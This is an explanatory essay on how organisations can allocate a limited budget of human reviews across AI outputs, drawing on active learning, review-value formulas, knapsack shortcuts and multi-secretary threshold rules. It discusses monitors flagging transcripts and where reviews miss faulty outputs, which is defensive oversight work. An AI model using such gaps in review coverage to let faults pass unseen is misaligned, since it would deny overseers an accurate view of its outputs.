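# Pool-based and stream-based sampling as models for allocating human review of AI outputs

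## What are pool-based and stream-based sampling?

Pool-based and stream-based sampling are two ways of choosing which AI outputs to review. Suppose an organisation's AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, such as answers to customers, code changes, or logs of small tasks it carried out by itself, and staff have time to check 50. Under pool-based sampling, the organisation compares all the outputs before choosing the 50. Under stream-based sampling, it decides whether to review each output as it arrives and cannot return to the ones it passed over.

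One output in twenty is a high review rate for a large AI developer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them.

Both methods come from active learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with expensive labels. A label is the right answer that a person attaches to an example, and programs that sort documents or recognise speech usually learn from labelled examples. Raw examples are often plentiful, but labelling them can take a long time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking up speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording, and marking up individual sounds takes 400 times as long. Active learning uses a stock or a flow of unlabelled items and a paid person who can label any of them. The current state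 of the model being trained helps determine which item the person labels next. The hope is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

Active learning often works. In an artificial example from Settles, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, and one trained on 30 points chosen by active learning classified 90% correctly. The gain was smaller on real text. With 30 labelled messages from baseball and hockey newsgroups, accuracy was 73% with random choice and 81% with active learning.

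If the items are outputs and the labels are reviews, this looks a lot like the organisation's problem. The fit is imperfect because labels are used to improve a model, while a review may be meant to catch a fault before it does harm.

### One round of each

In the pool-based version, the organisation waits until evening, when all 1,000 outputs are in. A program scores each output by how worthwhile a human review of it would be, and reviewers check the ten with the highest scores. The program adds their verdicts to the training data, retrains the scoring model, and uses the new model to rescore the remaining 990 outputs. Reviewers then check the top ten in the new ranking, and the process repeats until all 50 reviews have been used, after five rounds. This is adaptive selection, because the results of earlier reviews change the scores of the remaining outputs. An organisation could also skip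 the retraining and review the top 50 outputs in the first ranking.

The loop goes back to *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994), which tested it on 319,463 news headlines. Each run started with three examples of the category the classifier was meant to recognise. In each of 249 rounds, the classifier scored the unlabelled headlines, and the program picked four, looked up their labels and retrained the classifier. To reach a given level of effectiveness, this method needed as little as one five-hundredth as many labels as random selection.

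Much of that gain came from the categories being rare. The rarest contained 208 headlines in the whole collection. As Lewis and Gale pointed out, if one text in 1,000 belongs to a category and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the category. The same arithmetic applies to AI outputs. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, reviewing 50 random outputs a day will find a fault about once every 20 days.

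Stream-based sampling decides whether to send each output to a reviewer as it arrives throughout the day. The program scores the output and sends it for review only if the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, an output that scores 0.31 is never reviewed. If the next one scores 0.74, it goes to a reviewer, whose verdict updates the model before the third output arrives. If the threshold is too low, the 50 reviews run out early in the day, and if it is too high, some go unused. Pool-based sampling doesn't require guessing a threshold, because it ranks all the outputs together and selects the top 50.

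In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) gave this approach its classic form, which they called selective sampling. They developed the idea from an earlier conference paper, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*. Their method first draws an unlabelled item, which takes little effort, and then decides whether to request its label. It requests the label only when the item falls in the "region of uncertainty", the set of items on which two classifiers could fit every label so far and still disagree. Each label from this region shrinks it, and other labels add nothing.

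Updating the region after every label takes a lot of computation, so Cohn and his co-authors also described a version that works in batches and updates the region between them. Smaller batches used labels more efficiently, but the improvement shrank as the batch size approached one.

Fifteen years later, Settles's survey drew the distinction that most later accounts follow. A stream-based learner decides on items one at a time, while a pool-based learner ranks the whole collection before choosing. Settles also warned that some authors use "selective sampling" to mean the pool-based method, which still confuses readers of the older papers.

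*Interactive Algorithms* (Sabato and Hess, 2016) defines both exactly. A pool algorithm receives *m* items at the start and selects *q* of them in any order, seeing the response to each before selecting the next. A stream algorithm sees one item at a time and can do nothing, select the item and see the response, or stop. For the organisation, *m* is 1,000 and *q* is 50.

### Where the scores come from

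The simplest scoring rule is uncertainty sampling, which favours the items that the current model is least sure how to label. Suppose the model puts the probability that an output is faulty at *p*. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

An output with even odds of a fault scores 1, the maximum. At *p* = 0.2 the score is 0.72, and at *p* = 0.05 it is 0.29. The curve is symmetrical, so an output that is 95% likely to be faulty also scores 0.29. This scoring makes sense for teaching the classifier, but much less for stopping bad outputs. Lewis and Gale compared their method with relevance sampling, their name for picking the items *most* likely to belong to the category. A team looking for faults may well prefer relevance sampling.

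Query by committee uses several models instead of one. The models all fit the labels collected so far but differ on other items, and each item is scored by how much they disagree about it. An output that splits five models three to two scores high, and one they all agree on scores zero. Settles notes that committees of two or three have worked well in practice.

A single model can be confidently wrong about a kind of item it was not trained on, and a committee guards against this. Cohn and colleagues gave an example in which the first random sample happened to miss one of two separate regions that a neural network was supposed to learn. The network showed no uncertainty in that region, so ten further rounds of selection selected nothing from it.

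Uncertainty sampling and query by committee can each be used with a pool or a stream. Lewis and Gale ranked a pool by uncertainty, but the same score works on a stream if a label is requested whenever uncertainty passes a threshold. The original analysis of query by committee, which Lewis and Gale summarise, assumed an endless stream and two randomly drawn classifiers, with a label requested whenever the two disagreed. Later theorists proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of items seen, while the error falls almost as fast as if a person had labelled everything. Those assumptions include error-free labels and the existence of a perfect classifier. Lewis and Gale doubted that real tasks meet them, and human verdicts on AI outputs seem unlikely to.

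### The textbook trade-off

The usual account is that pool-based selection uses the expert's effort well because the program examines every candidate before asking about any. But the program has to hold and score the whole collection, and very large collections may not fit in memory. Stream-based selection needs little memory, but it has to make its early decisions with too little information and makes poorer use of the labels it already has, so the expert has to label more items for the same result. Settles cites limited processing power as well as limited memory as a reason to use streams, and suggests that they suit mobile and embedded devices.

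The same account then concedes much of its case against pools, because in practice memory is seldom the limit. The limit is the expert, who gets tired and has to be paid. If so, the expert's time matters more than memory in this trade-off, and an organisation that can afford 50 reviews a day has little reason to save storage if that means using its reviewers' time less well.

"Too little information" covers two shortages. The first is that the model has learned from few labels early on, so its scores are poor. This is also true of pool-based sampling (Lewis and Gale's classifier began with three examples), but an item underrated in the first round is still in the pool for the second, when the model's scores may be better. The second shortage occurs only in stream-based sampling. Even with perfect scores, a rule that handles one output at a time cannot determine whether a score of 0.74 will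 be among the day's top 50.

### Three constraints in one

The trade-off between memory and early decisions combines three constraints that an organisation can face separately: how much it can store, whether a decision can wait, and what it knows about the items still to come.

A stream-based algorithm can store every item it sees, but it must decide whether to select each one as it arrives. Sabato and Hess state that in their stream setting "the only direct restriction is on the timing of selecting elements". One of their simplest stream algorithms begins by recording the first *m* items without selecting any. It then has a whole pool in memory, but it is still a stream algorithm because it cannot go back and select any of those items.

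Suppose the organisation's AI system issues refunds. The organisation may keep every log for years, but a review can stop a wrong refund only if it happens before the money is sent. Conversely, a program that can store only 50 outputs can keep the best 50 candidates for review so far, replacing them as better ones arrive, so that people can review them in the evening.

Limited storage and the need to choose immediately were probably conflated because one can cause the other. Sabato and Hess list limited storage, along with deadlines, as a reason a choice cannot wait. But Cohn and colleagues filtered a stream because drawing an item cost much less than labelling it. They lost almost nothing by skipping an item, since a similar one would soon arrive. With refunds, reviewing a similar case later does not make up for skipping an earlier one.

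How much a team knows about future outputs is also separate from how soon it must decide. A refund team that has to decide immediately may still have last month's scores. If today's outputs resemble last month's, it can set the threshold at the score that 5% of past outputs exceeded and expect about 50 referrals. A team that launched its product this morning must decide just as quickly but has no past scores to use.

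Pool-based sampling doesn't entirely remove the problem of allocating reviews without knowing what will come later. An organisation that ranks its outputs every evening can compare all of that day's outputs, but it can't see the next day's. If reviewers' hours can move from one day to another, and a software update spoils 200 outputs the next day, the organisation would have done better to save some reviews for them. Over a month, it faces a stream-based problem because the daily pools arrive one at a time.

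The theory tends to assume partial knowledge of future items. Sabato and Hess assume that items come independently from a single unknown source in an endless stream, so their algorithm can always wait for a better one. An organisation reviewing AI outputs has limited time to wait. It also has to account for drift, a change over time in the outputs or in how they fail, which can make last month's threshold wrong without anyone noticing.

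### What one review costs

A review budget is the number of reviews, or of reviewer minutes, available in a period. Active learning mostly counts items. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, defines the budget as a limit *k* on how many items the annotator can label. It adds that the budget may now include the cost of running a language model, since such models can do some of the selecting and labelling. Counting items works when they all take about the same time to review, but review times for AI outputs vary widely.

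Traces of AI agents, the step-by-step records of systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, are slow to review. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with experience in software debugging marked every error in 148 traces. This took an average of 30 minutes per trace when the task was to research a question and 40 when it was to fix software. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $38 a trace, at $20 an hour.

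Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, reported review times of a similar order of magnitude. Their three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts already knew that each run had failed and only had to find the agent and step responsible, but they still marked between 15% and 30% of their answers as uncertain.

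Recordings of conversations are faster to review. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute session with a voice assistant.

These are times for building and checking evaluations, and a reviewer who only has to approve or reject an output might be quicker. But Deshpande and colleagues' annotators checked nothing outside the trace, such as whether a web page contained what the agent took from it, and doing so would add time. At 30 minutes each, the organisation's 50 daily reviews would take 25 hours, or about three full-time people, while at 7 minutes each one person could finish them in under six hours.

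Better tools can make reviews faster without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent's trace and tested it on twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, fitting more reviews into a budget by making each one shorter will not necessarily catch more faults.

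The unit of the budget also affects which outputs a team reviews first. Suppose a trace scores 0.9 and takes 40 minutes to read, while three voice sessions score 0.6 each and take 7 minutes each. A team that budgets by number of reviews would start with the trace because it has the highest score. If the team budgets by minutes instead, and trusts the scores as a measure of value, it would start with the three sessions, which together provide twice the value in about half the time.

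## What is a human review of an AI output for?

Whether a score measures value depends on what the organisation wants from a review. A review can provide a training label for the AI model or for an automatic monitor that checks its outputs. It can help estimate how often outputs are wrong. It can also catch a bad output so that someone can repair it. Researchers developed active learning for the first of these purposes.

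Review that teaches a monitor benefits future outputs. If a verdict helps the monitor recognise one kind of faulty answer, it improves the checking of every later answer of that kind, even if the customer read the reviewed answer days ago. The most useful items to review are those for which the model's prediction is uncertain, especially if many others resemble them. A verdict that a suspicious-looking answer was fine can improve the monitor as much as a verdict that it was faulty.

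Reviewing outputs for estimation gives a better estimate of the error rate, which managers might use to decide whether to keep the system running. No single output matters much, but the reviewed outputs have to represent all the others, including those that look fine. The simplest way to achieve this is to choose them at random. If two of 50 randomly chosen outputs are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If the team had instead reviewed the 50 most suspicious outputs and found 20 wrong, it would know only that at least 20 of the day's 1,000 outputs were wrong.

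When the purpose of a review is to catch and repair errors, it is meant to benefit the output under review and the people who rely on it. A review that finds nothing wrong leaves the output unchanged. For this purpose, review is most useful when an output is probably wrong, would do harm if left alone, and can be corrected in time.

### Four outputs and one free reviewer

Suppose four outputs arrive together and the reviewer has time for only one. To choose for catching and repairing, the team could use a formula from Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*:

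review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

Here *r* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* is its repairability, *h* is the impact of the error, and *q* is the cost of the review. Repairability is the product of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for whether the available evidence shows what needs to change and the other for whether there is a single clear way to change it. A wrong number that a table plainly contradicts gets 1 on both.

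The figures below are invented. Uncertainty is the entropy of the chance of error, as in uncertainty sampling, and cost is in minutes.

| Output | Chance wrong | Uncertainty | Repairability | Impact | Minutes | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty answer for a new product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 0.020 |
| Summary of a contract dispute | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 0.009 |
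| Price quote | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 2 | 5 | 0.280 |
| Answer about opening hours | 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 0.010 |

To train the monitor, the reviewer should check the warranty answer, because the monitor can't classify it as right or wrong. To estimate the error rate, the team should pick an output at random. Each of the four has the same chance of being picked, but over a whole day most picks will be like the output about opening hours, because most outputs are routine. Suppose that output is picked here. To find and fix an error, the reviewer should check the price quote, which takes five minutes to compare with the price list and correct.

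A reviewer choosing outputs for any of the three purposes would not pick the contract summary, although it is the output most likely to be wrong. A reviewer who did pick it would probably confirm that it was wrong and then have to rewrite most of it.

### Risk and review value

Ranking by risk alone puts the contract summary ahead of the price quote, at 0.90 to 0.70. Multiplying risk by repairability reverses the order, with the summary at 0.09 and the quote at 0.70. Multiplying by impact as well brings the scores to 0.27 and 1.40, which makes the ratio between them a little smaller, and dividing by minutes makes it larger again. To come first, the summary would need an impact above 93, compared with the quote's 2. Better risk scores wouldn't change this, because the order reverses even if both chances of error are exactly right.

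Work on allocating reviews often considers only the risk that an output is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing which AI answers to financial questions people should check, and judged them by the share of errors that reached a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer could have corrected them. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, choosing them by a score computed from the model's internal activity sent reviewers more of the errors than choosing them by the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. The difference was 7.5 percentage points for one model and 12 points for another.

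Choosing outputs for review by risk alone is enough when every error that people find gets corrected. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) tested ways of ordering the items in two logic datasets for human relabelling, and tracked how accurate each dataset became as simulated reviewers worked through it. A reviewer who finds a wrong label during relabelling replaces it immediately, so finding an error and fixing it are almost the same job.

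Park and his co-authors tested what happens when they are different jobs. They took 120 facts from two public datasets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims, and made 720 answers from them. Half were correct, and each of the other 360 contained a planted error, such as a changed number, a reversed direction ("rose" for "fell"), an unsupported addition, an overstated scope or a conclusion that didn't follow. The review budget was 20% of the answers, or 144.

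The first of two measures was the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed. It was 0.605 when the answers were ranked by risk and 0.600 when they were ranked by review value. With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, the lowest possible share is 0.600, so almost every review went to a wrong answer under both rankings, and neither could have done much better.

The second measure is the share of wrong answers still exposed after repair. A wrong answer stops counting as exposed only if it was reviewed and the public data determine the correction. Ranking by risk left 0.881 of the wrong answers exposed, ranking by review value left 0.716, and random selection left 0.911. The risk ranking selected about 43 repairable errors, and the review-value ranking selected about 102. By this measure, the risk ranking was hardly better than random selection, even though nearly all the answers it selected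 were wrong.

This result came from choosing different errors rather than detecting more of them. Park and colleagues also compared formulas that all used the same, stronger risk score. The exposed share was 0.767 with risk alone and 0.600 with risk times repairability. Adding impact raised it to 0.667, because some reviews then went to serious errors that the data couldn't fix.

Despite this improvement, ranking by review value left more harm in place than ranking by risk when the researchers weighted each unreviewed error by its severity (0.668 against 0.549). It found nearly all the changed numbers but none of the overstated scopes. An organisation that cares most about its worst errors might reasonably prefer the risk ranking here.

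The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the errors and half of all the answers were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. But the advantage remained with 5% of answers wrong, where the exposed share was 0.632 by risk and 0.551 by review value.

The way the researchers set repairability is a bigger concern. They assigned it by type of error, so every changed number counted as repairable and no overstated scope did. The ranking used separate ratings of the same types. The test therefore shows that knowing which types are repairable helps, but not that anyone can judge this for real outputs. The advantage also disappeared (0.888 against 0.881) when the researchers added 0.2 to both of the ratings behind repairability. This is probably because mismatched conclusions then moved ahead of changed numbers. Mismatched conclusions had the highest impact,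 but the test treated them as beyond repair.

The second measure also doesn't count withdrawing an answer or warning the person who received it, which may be the most useful things a reviewer can do when an output is hard to fix. If ten minutes' reading justifies withdrawing the contract summary, its repairability rises to 1 and its review value to 0.27, almost as high as the price quote's. Repairability depends on what the reviewer has the power to do and on whether the output has already been sent.

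### When some reviews take longer

All reviews in the main test take the same time. When review times differ, the formula divides by review time, and the team works down the list until time runs out. This is a shortcut for finding the best set of outputs to review in a fixed number of minutes, which is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable load under a weight limit.

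Reading the outputs with the highest value per minute first can fail badly when the time budget is small. Suppose a reviewer has an hour. A short answer has a value of 1 and takes five minutes to read, while an agent's trace has a value of 10 and takes sixty. The short answer has the higher value per minute (0.20 against 0.17), so the reviewer reads it first. That leaves too little time for the trace, and the reviewer gets a total value of 1 instead of 10.

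Comparing the finished list with the best single item, and taking whichever is worth more, prevents the worst of this. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that this rule achieves at least 43% of the best possible value. The guarantee holds even when reviews overlap, so that a second output with the same fault is worth less than the first. It requires the reviewer to skip any item that doesn't fit and continue down the list; stopping there lowers the guarantee to 36%.

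With a large budget, the problem nearly disappears. If the values of separate reviews add up, the shortcut falls short of the best total by at most the value of the first item that doesn't fit in the budget. *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem* (2026) uses this fact in its proofs. In numerical tests in *Large W limit of the knapsack problem* (2021), the shortcut also came close to the best total when the budget was much larger than any single item. Suppose the budget is 1,500 minutes, enough for fifty reviews at 30 minutes each. If no trace takes more than 40 minutes, the shortcut fills at least 1,460 of those minutes with the outputs that offer the most value per minute, so it loses less than 3% of the best total.

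Bad estimates of value are a more serious problem than the arithmetic of packing reviews into the available time. A score that ranks outputs correctly by value may still not be good enough to divide by minutes, because division also requires that a score twice as high means twice the value.

Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, encountered this problem when teaching a program to find names in news text. They divided a standard uncertainty score by annotation time, and this did worse than random selection. After they rescaled the score so that it rose roughly in line with the benefit, the same method did better than active learning that ignored annotation time.

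The same could happen to the team that preferred three voice sessions scoring 0.6 to one trace scoring 0.9. Suppose that, in its records, 40% of outputs scoring 0.9 are faulty, but only 5% of those scoring 0.6 are. The expected number of faults per minute of review is then 0.010 for the trace and 0.007 for each session, so the team should review the trace first after all.

### The pull towards short documents

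Dividing each item's benefit score by the time it takes to review can also push a selection rule towards whatever is quickest to read. *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2015) explains that if the benefit scores hardly differ, the time decides the order. If every item gets the same score, the rule picks the quickest first. In the paper's task, labelling the parts of speech in newspaper sentences, the quickest sentences were nearly always the shortest, and these contained disproportionately little information. When labelling times were estimated, the constant score did much worse than random selection. A monitor that gives every flagged output a score between 0.90 and 0.95 would create the same problem, and a trace that takes 40 minutes to read would hardly ever reach a reviewer.

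*CAL-Log* (Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, 2026) calls this tendency "length-greedy collapse", in which a selection rule uses up the informative short documents early and then has little left to gain from. The paper's remedy is to assume that reading time grows with the logarithm of length, so that a 500-word document takes about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one, rather than the ten times a linear model would give.

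Their evidence for the collapse is mixed. They compared the two cost models on ten text-classification datasets, with simulated reading times, and measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms. The linear version was ahead after 30 minutes (0.68 to 0.58) but behind after 60 (0.55 to 0.58) and 90 (0.58 to 0.64), which fits a collapse. However, on the six datasets where the target score of 0.80 was reachable, the linear version reached it sooner on average, in 32 minutes against 38.

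*Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) doesn't report the collapse, although Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya credit it with the discovery. It found that dividing by sentence length generally saved annotators' time, and that the best selection method depended on what the project paid for. Choosing the longest sentences worked rather well if annotators were paid by the sentence, but worse than random selection if they were paid by the word.

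Accounting for review time tends to favour short items when benefit scores are poor, but it doesn't inevitably do so. For AI outputs, it is probably safer to check what the selection rule leaves out. If it never selects a long trace, the team should ask whether long traces really offer too little benefit for the time they take to review, or whether the scores just fail to tell them apart.

### Sending people part of a judgement

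Another way to deal with expensive reviews is to make them smaller. Tomanek and Hahn tried this in active learning by having annotators label only the words in a sentence that the program was unsure about. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to complex judgements in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

In one study, an AI model scored papers on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A selection rule then chose a few of those aspects for a person to judge too. The rule multiplies how much an aspect matters to the final score by how much of the human opinion on it cannot be predicted from the AI's scores.

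On 3,408 papers, human opinions on three aspects (evidence for the claims, originality and significance) predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as human opinions on all ten. With one of the AI models, the average error on a ten-point scale was 0.475 points with human opinions on three aspects, 0.481 with human opinions on all ten, and about 0.70 with the AI's aspect scores alone. The three aspects were the same for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked equally well.

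A more obvious rule, asking people wherever the AI's scores are likely to differ from theirs, did clearly worse. If an AI model always scores clarity two points too high, its scores differ from reviewers' scores on every paper, but a program can subtract two points without asking anyone. A person adds more on an aspect where the AI gives every paper much the same score and human opinions vary.

The study doesn't show that shortening the form saves reviewers time, and Tan and colleagues don't claim it does. A reviewer has to read the paper whether the form has three questions or ten. No reviewer in the study answered a shorter form. The researchers used a language model to extract opinions on each aspect from old reviews, and the scores they were trying to predict came from the same reviews, which probably inflates the results.

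The rule also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. A rule based on variation in human opinion can't detect the importance of something reviewers rarely mention. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always check such aspects and that some randomly chosen papers get a full review. Both precautions seem at least as necessary for AI agents, because a rare problem may be the most important one.

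### Which parts of active learning carry over

When reviews are used to teach a monitor, nearly all of active learning applies. Uncertainty is a sensible score for choosing items, retraining between batches improves the next choice, and the team can stop when further labels no longer improve the monitor. Skipping an item does little harm if a similar one will arrive soon. The main correction is to measure review effort in minutes instead of labels.

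When the purpose of review is estimation, the budget still applies, but the score alone can't determine which outputs are reviewed. Every output needs a known sampling probability above zero, because a kind of output that nobody ever reviews can't affect the estimate. The difference between pool-based and stream-based sampling is also smaller. A program that sends each arriving output to a reviewer with a 5% chance needs no threshold and no knowledge of later outputs. It will select about 50 of the day's 1,000 outputs, usually between 36 and 64, and the sample is about as useful as one drawn from the full pool in the evening.

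When review is meant to catch and repair errors, the ranking and the budget carry over, but outputs have to be scored by review value instead of uncertainty. Retraining becomes optional, because correcting one price quote doesn't usually change the benefit of correcting another. It helps only if the verdicts improve the remaining scores or reveal a shared cause. Review has no natural stopping point, since new errors appear each day however good the monitor has become. Skipping an output is also a loss, as with the refunds, because reviewing a similar one later doesn't repair the one that was skipped.

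## How much is lost by deciding one output at a time when the scores are fixed?

The review value that stream-based selection loses over a whole day can be calculated exactly if each output's score equals its review value, is known on arrival and never changes. Mathematicians call this the multi-secretary problem, after an employer who interviews *n* candidates one at a time, can hire *k* of them, and must accept or reject each on the spot. Here the candidates are outputs, and hiring one means reviewing it.

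The benchmark is a pool, from which the organisation picks the *k* outputs with the highest scores at the end of the day. No stream-based rule can beat it, because the pool contains every output the rule could have chosen. A rule's regret is the average amount by which its total value falls short of the pool's.

### Two outputs and one review

Suppose two outputs arrive, the reviewer has time for one, and each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a pool, the reviewer gets the output with the higher score, which averages 2/3.

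In a stream, the program has to decide on the first output before it sees the second. The second output's score averages 1/2, so the program should accept the first if it scores above 1/2. That happens half the time, and the accepted score then averages 3/4. The other half of the time, the reviewer gets the second output, which averages 1/2. The overall average is 5/8, which is 1/24 (about 0.04) lower than the 2/3 average from choosing after seeing both.

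The best rule for a longer stream is found the same way, working backward from the last output. With three outputs and one review, the program should accept the first output only if it scores above 5/8, the average score it can expect if it waits for the last two. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) gives results for long streams when lower scores are better. Converted to the case where higher scores are better, they show that the best stream rule falls short of a perfect score of 1 by about 2/*n* on average, and the pool by about 1/*n*. With 1,000 outputs and one review, the average score is about 0.998 for the stream and 0.999 for the pool.

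### Fifty reviews for 1,000 outputs

The organisation with 1,000 outputs a day can review 50 of them, and scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the highest score is 1000/1001, the second highest is 999/1001, and the fiftieth highest is 951/1001. Pool-based sampling selects the top 50, whose scores add up to 48.7 on average.

Reviewing the first 50 outputs to arrive ignores the scores, so it yields 50 × 0.5 = 25.

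On average, 50 outputs a day pass a threshold of 0.95, and their mean score is 0.975. The number that pass varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9. If 57 pass, the last seven get no review, and if 43 pass, seven reviews go unused. On average, 2.7 reviews go unused each day, so the scores of the reviewed outputs add up to about 47.3 × 0.975 ≈ 46.1.

A slightly lower threshold does much better. At 0.935, about 65 outputs pass on an average day, so the organisation almost always uses all 50 reviews, and the total rises to about 48.3. An unused review lowers the total by nearly a full point, while reviewing an output that scores 0.94 instead of one that scores 0.95 lowers it by only 0.01. The drawback is that the reviews usually run out after about 770 outputs, so nobody checks the outputs from the last quarter of the day.

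The program can do better still by updating the threshold after every output, using the formula

threshold = 1 − (reviews left) / (outputs left)

The threshold starts at 0.95. If 30 reviews have gone by the time 500 outputs have arrived, 20 remain for the other 500, and the threshold is 0.96. If only 20 have gone, it is 0.94. This rule always uses all 50 reviews, because the threshold drops to zero if there are ever as many reviews left as outputs. Bray (2019), in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*, gives a formula for its expected loss at each step:

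expected loss = *r*(1 − *r*) / (2(*t* + 1))

Here *t* is the number of outputs left and *r* is the number of reviews left divided by *t*. These losses add up to 0.13 over the whole day, for a total of 48.6. More than half of the loss comes from the last 100 outputs.

The table compares the average loss of each rule for this organisation and for one a hundred times larger.

| Rule | Loss with 50 reviews for 1,000 outputs | Loss with 5,000 reviews for 100,000 outputs |
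|---|---|---|
| Review the first to arrive | 23.7 | 2,375 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.95 | 2.7 | 27 |
| Best fixed threshold (about 0.935 and 0.949) | 0.4 | 4 |
| Threshold updated after every output | 0.13 | 0.24 |

When the number of outputs grows a hundredfold, the loss from a fixed threshold grows about tenfold, while the loss from the updated threshold less than doubles.

### What one remaining review is worth

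The updated threshold is a shortcut. The best possible rule compares each output with the value of keeping a review for later. Write *J*(*t*, *c*) for the total the program can expect, if it plays perfectly, from *t* outputs still to come and *c* reviews. If it rejects the current output, it can expect *J*(*t*, *c*). If it accepts an output with value *v*, it can expect *v* + *J*(*t*, *c* − 1). So it should accept when

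*v* ≥ *J*(*t*, *c*) − *J*(*t*, *c* − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of one remaining review. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (Zhang, 2026) includes a short proof that this rule is optimal.

With three outputs and two reviews, a program that rejects the first output can review both of the others, which are worth 1 in total. If it accepts the first, it has one review left for the other two, which is worth 5/8. Keeping the second review is therefore worth 1 − 5/8 = 3/8, so the program should accept any first output that scores above 3/8. The shortcut would set a similar threshold of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. With only one review, the best threshold for the first output was higher, at 5/8, because each review is worth more when the team has fewer of them.

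For 1,000 outputs and 50 reviews, *J* has about 50,000 values, and a computer can compute them in well under a second by working backwards from the end of the day. An organisation that knows how its scores are distributed can therefore use the exact rule.

The shortcut is easier to explain, though, and because it can use percentiles, the scores don't need to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. When 20 reviews remain for 500 outputs, the program selects an output for review if its score would have ranked in the top 4% of last month's scores.

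### Why updating works

A fixed threshold does not adjust to how many outputs the program has already selected for review that day. Chance deviations therefore accumulate, and by evening the number selected differs from the number planned by an amount that grows with the square root of *n*. If the reviews run out early, the program skips every later output, even one that scores 0.999.

Updating the threshold spreads a surplus or shortage of reviews over all the remaining outputs. Suppose 35 reviews have been used by midday instead of the expected 25. The threshold then rises from 0.95 to 0.97, and about ten afternoon outputs miss a review they would otherwise have had. But those outputs score between 0.95 and 0.97, hardly more than the lowest-scoring outputs reviewed in the morning.

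Bray explains the small loss using the pool's cutoff, the lowest score that would be selected from the pool. In the 1,000-output example this is the fiftieth-best score, which on about two days in three lies between 0.943 and 0.957. Outputs that score 0.80 or 0.99 are easy to decide on, so the program makes most of its mistakes close to the cutoff, where a wrong choice loses about a hundredth of a point. As *n* grows, with *k* in proportion, the chance of a mistake on any one output and the loss from that mistake both shrink like 1/√*n*. The expected loss per output therefore shrinks like 1/*n*, and the total over the stream grows like the logarithm of *n*.

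Bray proves that for evenly spread scores, the loss is at most log(*n* + 1)/8, using natural logarithms, whatever the number of reviews. That bound is 0.86 for 1,000 outputs and 1.44 for 100,000. Logarithmic growth is unavoidable, because when there are reviews for half the outputs, even the best rule loses at least log(*n*)/16 − 1/4.

On average, the updated rule uses its last review about 19 outputs before the end of the day, so a very serious output that arrives after that goes unreviewed. This hardly affects the average total, but a team that mainly fears the single worst output of the day might want to hold a review or two in reserve.

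### Scores that come in grades

Many monitors give each output one of a few grades instead of a fine-grained score. Suppose a monitor grades a third of outputs high, a third medium and a third low, and reviewers can check half of all outputs. Under a plan fixed in advance, they might check every high output and a random half of the medium ones. This uses up the available reviews at the right pace on average, but on many days the reviews run out early. High outputs that arrive after that go unreviewed, even though reviewers have already checked some medium ones.

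Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, use this example and propose a rule that avoids the problem. The rule tracks the ratio of reviews left to outputs left. While the ratio is below 1/2, the program accepts only high outputs. From 1/2 up to 5/6 it accepts medium ones too, and above 5/6 it accepts everything. The program accepts a third of arrivals when only high outputs qualify, which raises the ratio towards 1/2, and two thirds when medium outputs also qualify, which lowers it again. The ratio therefore stays near 1/2 until almost the end of the day, which leaves enough reviews for the high outputs still to come.

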